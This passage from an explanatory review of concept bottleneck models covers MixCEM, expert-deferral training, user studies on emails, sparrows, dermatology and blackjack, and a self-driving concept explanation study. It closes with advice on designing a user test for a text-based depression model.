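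Their remedy, MixCEM, gives each concept a fixed pair of vectors and adds an adjustment that depends on the input. It multiplies the adjustment by 1 − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of the concept's probability in bits. The factor is 0.92 when p = 0.99, 0.53 when p = 0.9, and 0 when p = 0.5. Concept predictions tend to be less certain on unfamiliar inputs, which shrinks the adjustments.

The table gives accuracy before any corrections on the bird photographs, with a quarter of the usual concepts.

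| Model | Clean photographs | 5% of pixels corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 56.5% | not given |
| Concept vectors | 74.4% | 24.1% |
| MixCEM | 74.5% | 29.7% |

MixCEM's advantage was much larger after corrections. On noisy animal photographs with a tenth of the concepts, it improved on concept vectors by up to about 48%, though it didn't always recover the accuracy it had on clean images. It also needs someone who can recognise the concept in the degraded input. If the network is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar input, it will keep its adjustments large.

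These experiments all used images. A builder with a text model could run a similar test on posts from a forum that the model wasn't trained on. If people correct every concept and task accuracy is still well below its usual level, information outside the concepts may be distorting the answers, or the concepts may relate to the answer differently on the new forum.

### Experts who make mistakes

If a concept predictor is right 90% of the time and an expert 80%, having the expert overrule the model on every case makes the concept values less accurate. The expert can still improve them by answering only where the model is uncertain, for example on cases where it is right 60% of the time.

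Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, train the model to make this choice. Each concept predictor has an extra output that means "ask the expert", and so does the label predictor. In the loss they start from, a mistake by the model costs 1. Asking costs a fixed amount c, plus 1 if the expert is wrong. If the model is right with probability p and the expert with probability a, asking is worthwhile when

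1 − p > c + (1 − a), which is the same as p < a − c.

With c = 0.05, the thresholds are as follows.

| Expert's accuracy | Ask if the model's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 80% | 75% |
| 60% | 55% |

Pugnana and colleagues simulated experts at these three levels of accuracy on artificial data. When the penalty for asking the expert was below 0.05, the model could leave every final answer to the expert. The system was then always right, but this reflects the simulated expert's accuracy more than the model's. Reports of such a system's accuracy should therefore include how often it asks the expert.

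The training data has to include the expert's own answers, mistakes included, so the model can learn where the expert is reliable. Few datasets include these answers. For the bird dataset, Pugnana and colleagues randomly generated human answers based on the uncertainty that annotators had recorded, and assumed that humans always identified the species correctly. A clinic could collect this data by asking two or three clinicians to label the same few hundred texts. The model would need new data whenever different clinicians took over.

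### 705 people, emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran the largest test with real users, in two studies. In one, 363 people decided whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person judged ten items and never found out whether their answers were right. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight and wrong on two.

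Both models used six concepts, independent training and a logistic regression as the label predictor. The email concepts, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone", are partly a matter of opinion. The sparrow concepts, such as "striped chest", are easier to verify, and the researchers used only photographs in which all six were clearly visible.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four levels of support.

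| Support | Emails, accuracy | Sparrows, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Anyone who accepted the model's label every time would have scored 80%. People who saw only the label scored about the same, and people who also saw the concepts scored 2 or 3 points higher.

On the emails, all three kinds of support beat no support and didn't differ significantly from one another. On the sparrows, both versions with concepts beat no support, while the label alone didn't. But neither version with concepts was significantly better than the label alone. With about 90 people per group, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is at least 3.6 points, so the studies could easily have missed a real benefit of 2 to 4 points.

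#### When the model was wrong

Concepts are supposed to help people notice the model's mistakes, and on the emails they apparently did. When the model was wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, against 55% for people who saw only the label (p = 0.047). Because the model was wrong on a fifth of the emails, this 13-point gain adds less than 3 points to overall accuracy.

The sparrow study found no such effect. The significant gains came from photographs that the model got right, where accuracy was 74% without support, 85% with the label, 90% with fixed concepts and 89% with editable concepts. The rounded averages imply that, on photographs the model got wrong, people were right roughly 69% of the time without support and about 50% of the time with fixed concepts. That difference wasn't significant, but it is a reason to report results separately for photographs the model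 got right and wrong, since an explanation can also make people more willing to follow a wrong answer.

#### Who edited the concepts

About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did (31 of 87 on the emails and 30 of 86 on the sparrows). The others mostly edited sensibly, but most of the model's concept mistakes went uncorrected. On the sparrows, participants changed 33% of the wrong concept values and 5% of the right ones. On the emails, where the right value is harder to determine, they changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the right ones.

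Editing a concept made no difference to how accurately people judged the emails. They were right 82% of the time when they edited a concept and 83% when they didn't. On the sparrows, they were right 88% of the time with an edit and 79% without.

The only significant advantage in overall accuracy over showing the label alone was on the sparrows, after the researchers excluded participants who had never edited anything. Those who remained scored 86%, against 79% for the label-only group (p = 0.049). This is weak evidence that editing helps, because the excluded participants, who must have scored roughly 77%, were probably less motivated. Removing the least engaged third of the label-only group might have raised its average too.

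Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem of self-selection. They argue that it can't explain the whole result, because excluding the same kind of people from the email study brought no improvement. But effort may help more when the concepts are visible in a photograph than when they are a matter of opinion, whether or not anyone edits the concepts.

#### Confidence and trust

In the sparrow task, people who could edit the concepts were more confident in their answers than people without support, with a median of 4 versus 3 on a scale from 0 to 6. In the email task, confidence didn't differ between groups.

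Overall trust in the model didn't differ significantly either. People who had edited concepts gave lower ratings than the label-only group on one of the eight trust statements, that the system does the task better than a novice. The medians were 3.5 against 4 on the emails and 4 against 5 on the sparrows. People who had just found mistakes in the concepts may have had good reason to trust the model less, and lower trust is harmful only if it leads them to reject correct answers.

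Bogani and colleagues conclude that these models are most likely to help when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people use the controls. The two studies can't separate the effects of the first two conditions, because the sparrow task was both less familiar and based on clearer concepts. The email study is closer to most text and psychiatric applications, and the editing controls had no measurable benefit there. Participants in the sparrow study may also have been unusually careful, because the researchers excluded 209 of the 551 people they recruited, mainly for failing attention checks or repeatedly leaving the browser tab.

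### Dermatologists and card players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested editable concepts with specialists. Twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images, with help from a model that was right on seven of them. The doctors were right 78% of the time. The study had no group without support, so we can't tell how well they would have done alone.

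Seven of the twelve doctors edited concepts. They made 93 edits, 14 of which changed the model's diagnosis. The edits generally made the concept values more accurate but mostly did not do the same for the diagnoses. Furby and colleagues suspect that the model relied on different concepts than the doctors did. In the simulations, by contrast, correct concept values clearly improved the model's answers.

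The doctors agreed with the model's original diagnosis on 66% of the images where they edited a concept and 82% of the images where they did not. Furby and colleagues conclude that editing brought the doctors' trust closer to the model's accuracy of 70%. A simpler explanation is that doctors edited concepts when they already thought the diagnosis was wrong.

A second experiment had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with advice from one of two models. One recommended the best move 99% of the time and the other 81%. The concepts included the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card.

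| Support | Best move chosen, better model | Best move chosen, weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Advice and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |

Players who were shown the concepts played better than those who weren't (p = 0.042), but the test was one-tailed, which counts only differences in the expected direction, and each group had 13 players. Letting players edit the concepts didn't improve play significantly further. Only 23 of the 52 players with editing controls used them.

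Furby and colleagues classified 160 of the 243 Blackjack edits as attempts to explore how the model reacts, rather than as corrections, and players later reversed 60 edits. The controls were sliders, even for concepts that can only be true or false. Bogani and colleagues criticise this because a value in between is hard to interpret. A builder could offer separate buttons for "correct this" and "what if?" to record which the user meant.

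Das (2023) reports in *State2Explanation* that concept-based explanations significantly improved people's performance at Connect 4 and a simulated moon landing. According to Bogani and colleagues, each group had only 15 people, who played without help before and after a session with explanations. The study therefore measured how well the explanations taught the games rather than how well they support decisions. The players also couldn't edit the concepts.

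### Drivers who predict what a car will do

Concepts can also help people predict a machine's behaviour. MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes a 2026 test by researchers from MIT and Motional, which develops automated cars. Their system, CW-Net, fits into the middle of the neural network that plans the car's path. It turns the network's internal activity into concepts such as "close to cyclist", which the last part of the network has to use to decide what to do. The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled driving scenes and designed it to copy the original planner's decisions.

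One test used a robotaxi on a private track, with a safety driver on board. The car always stopped when it approached a cyclist, and the driver assumed that it had detected the cyclist. The model's concepts showed that it hadn't. The planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and the car stopped only because its emergency brake took over at close range. A driver who knows this can slow down or take control earlier.

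In larger online studies with real scenes from Las Vegas, the explanations significantly improved people's predictions of what the car would do next. Neither test asked people to correct a concept. The results support using concepts to find out when a model is likely to fail, which Bogani and colleagues didn't measure directly. A clinic could run a similar test by showing staff texts and asking them to predict which ones the depression model will misjudge.

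### A user test worth running

Bogani and colleagues' four groups are a good starting point for testing whether a concept model helps clinicians spot depression in written accounts, but they leave out an important comparison, a group shown a black box's label. Their label-only group saw the bottleneck model's label, so the study doesn't measure the effect of any accuracy lost by using a bottleneck. If a black box is right 85% of the time and the bottleneck model 80%, people who mostly accept the black box's label may do better than people who study the bottleneck model's concepts.

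| Group sees the text and | What the group is for |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | Shows whether any support helps |
| The best black box's label | Shows whether the bottleneck's benefits outweigh its lower accuracy |
| The bottleneck's label | Separates the effect of the concepts from the effect of the label |
| The bottleneck's label and concepts | Shows whether seeing the concepts helps |
| The bottleneck's label and editable concepts | Shows whether editing adds anything |

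To avoid self-selection bias, the main analysis should include everyone in a group, whether or not they edited anything. To test editing itself, the builder can choose half the texts at random and, for those texts, require people in the last group to confirm or change every concept before they answer. If accuracy is higher on those texts, the checking caused the improvement, because the participants didn't choose when to do it.

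The test needs more people than most studies have had. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 79% and 83% requires about 1,500 answers per group. That means 150 people per group judging ten texts each, or about 220 if answers by the same person are slightly correlated (0.05). Few builders can recruit that many clinicians. A smaller number could each judge texts with every kind of support, in an order that varies from person to person, but people who have already seen the concepts may keep looking for them in texts without support.

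The share of texts the model gets wrong in the test should be close to the share in real use. Adding extra mistakes would make it easier to measure how people handle them, but would also teach people to distrust the model. The builder should report users' accuracy separately for texts the model gets right and texts it gets wrong, along with the time per text. If checking six concepts doubles the time and adds two points of accuracy, having a second clinician read the text might be a better use of the extra time.

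Before recruiting users for a test, the builder should have two or three people label the concepts in about 100 texts and use their answers as corrections. This pilot takes little effort, and the corrections will include real human mistakes. If they don't make the model's answers more accurate, the editing controls are unlikely to help users, and the builder should fix the concepts or the label predictor first.
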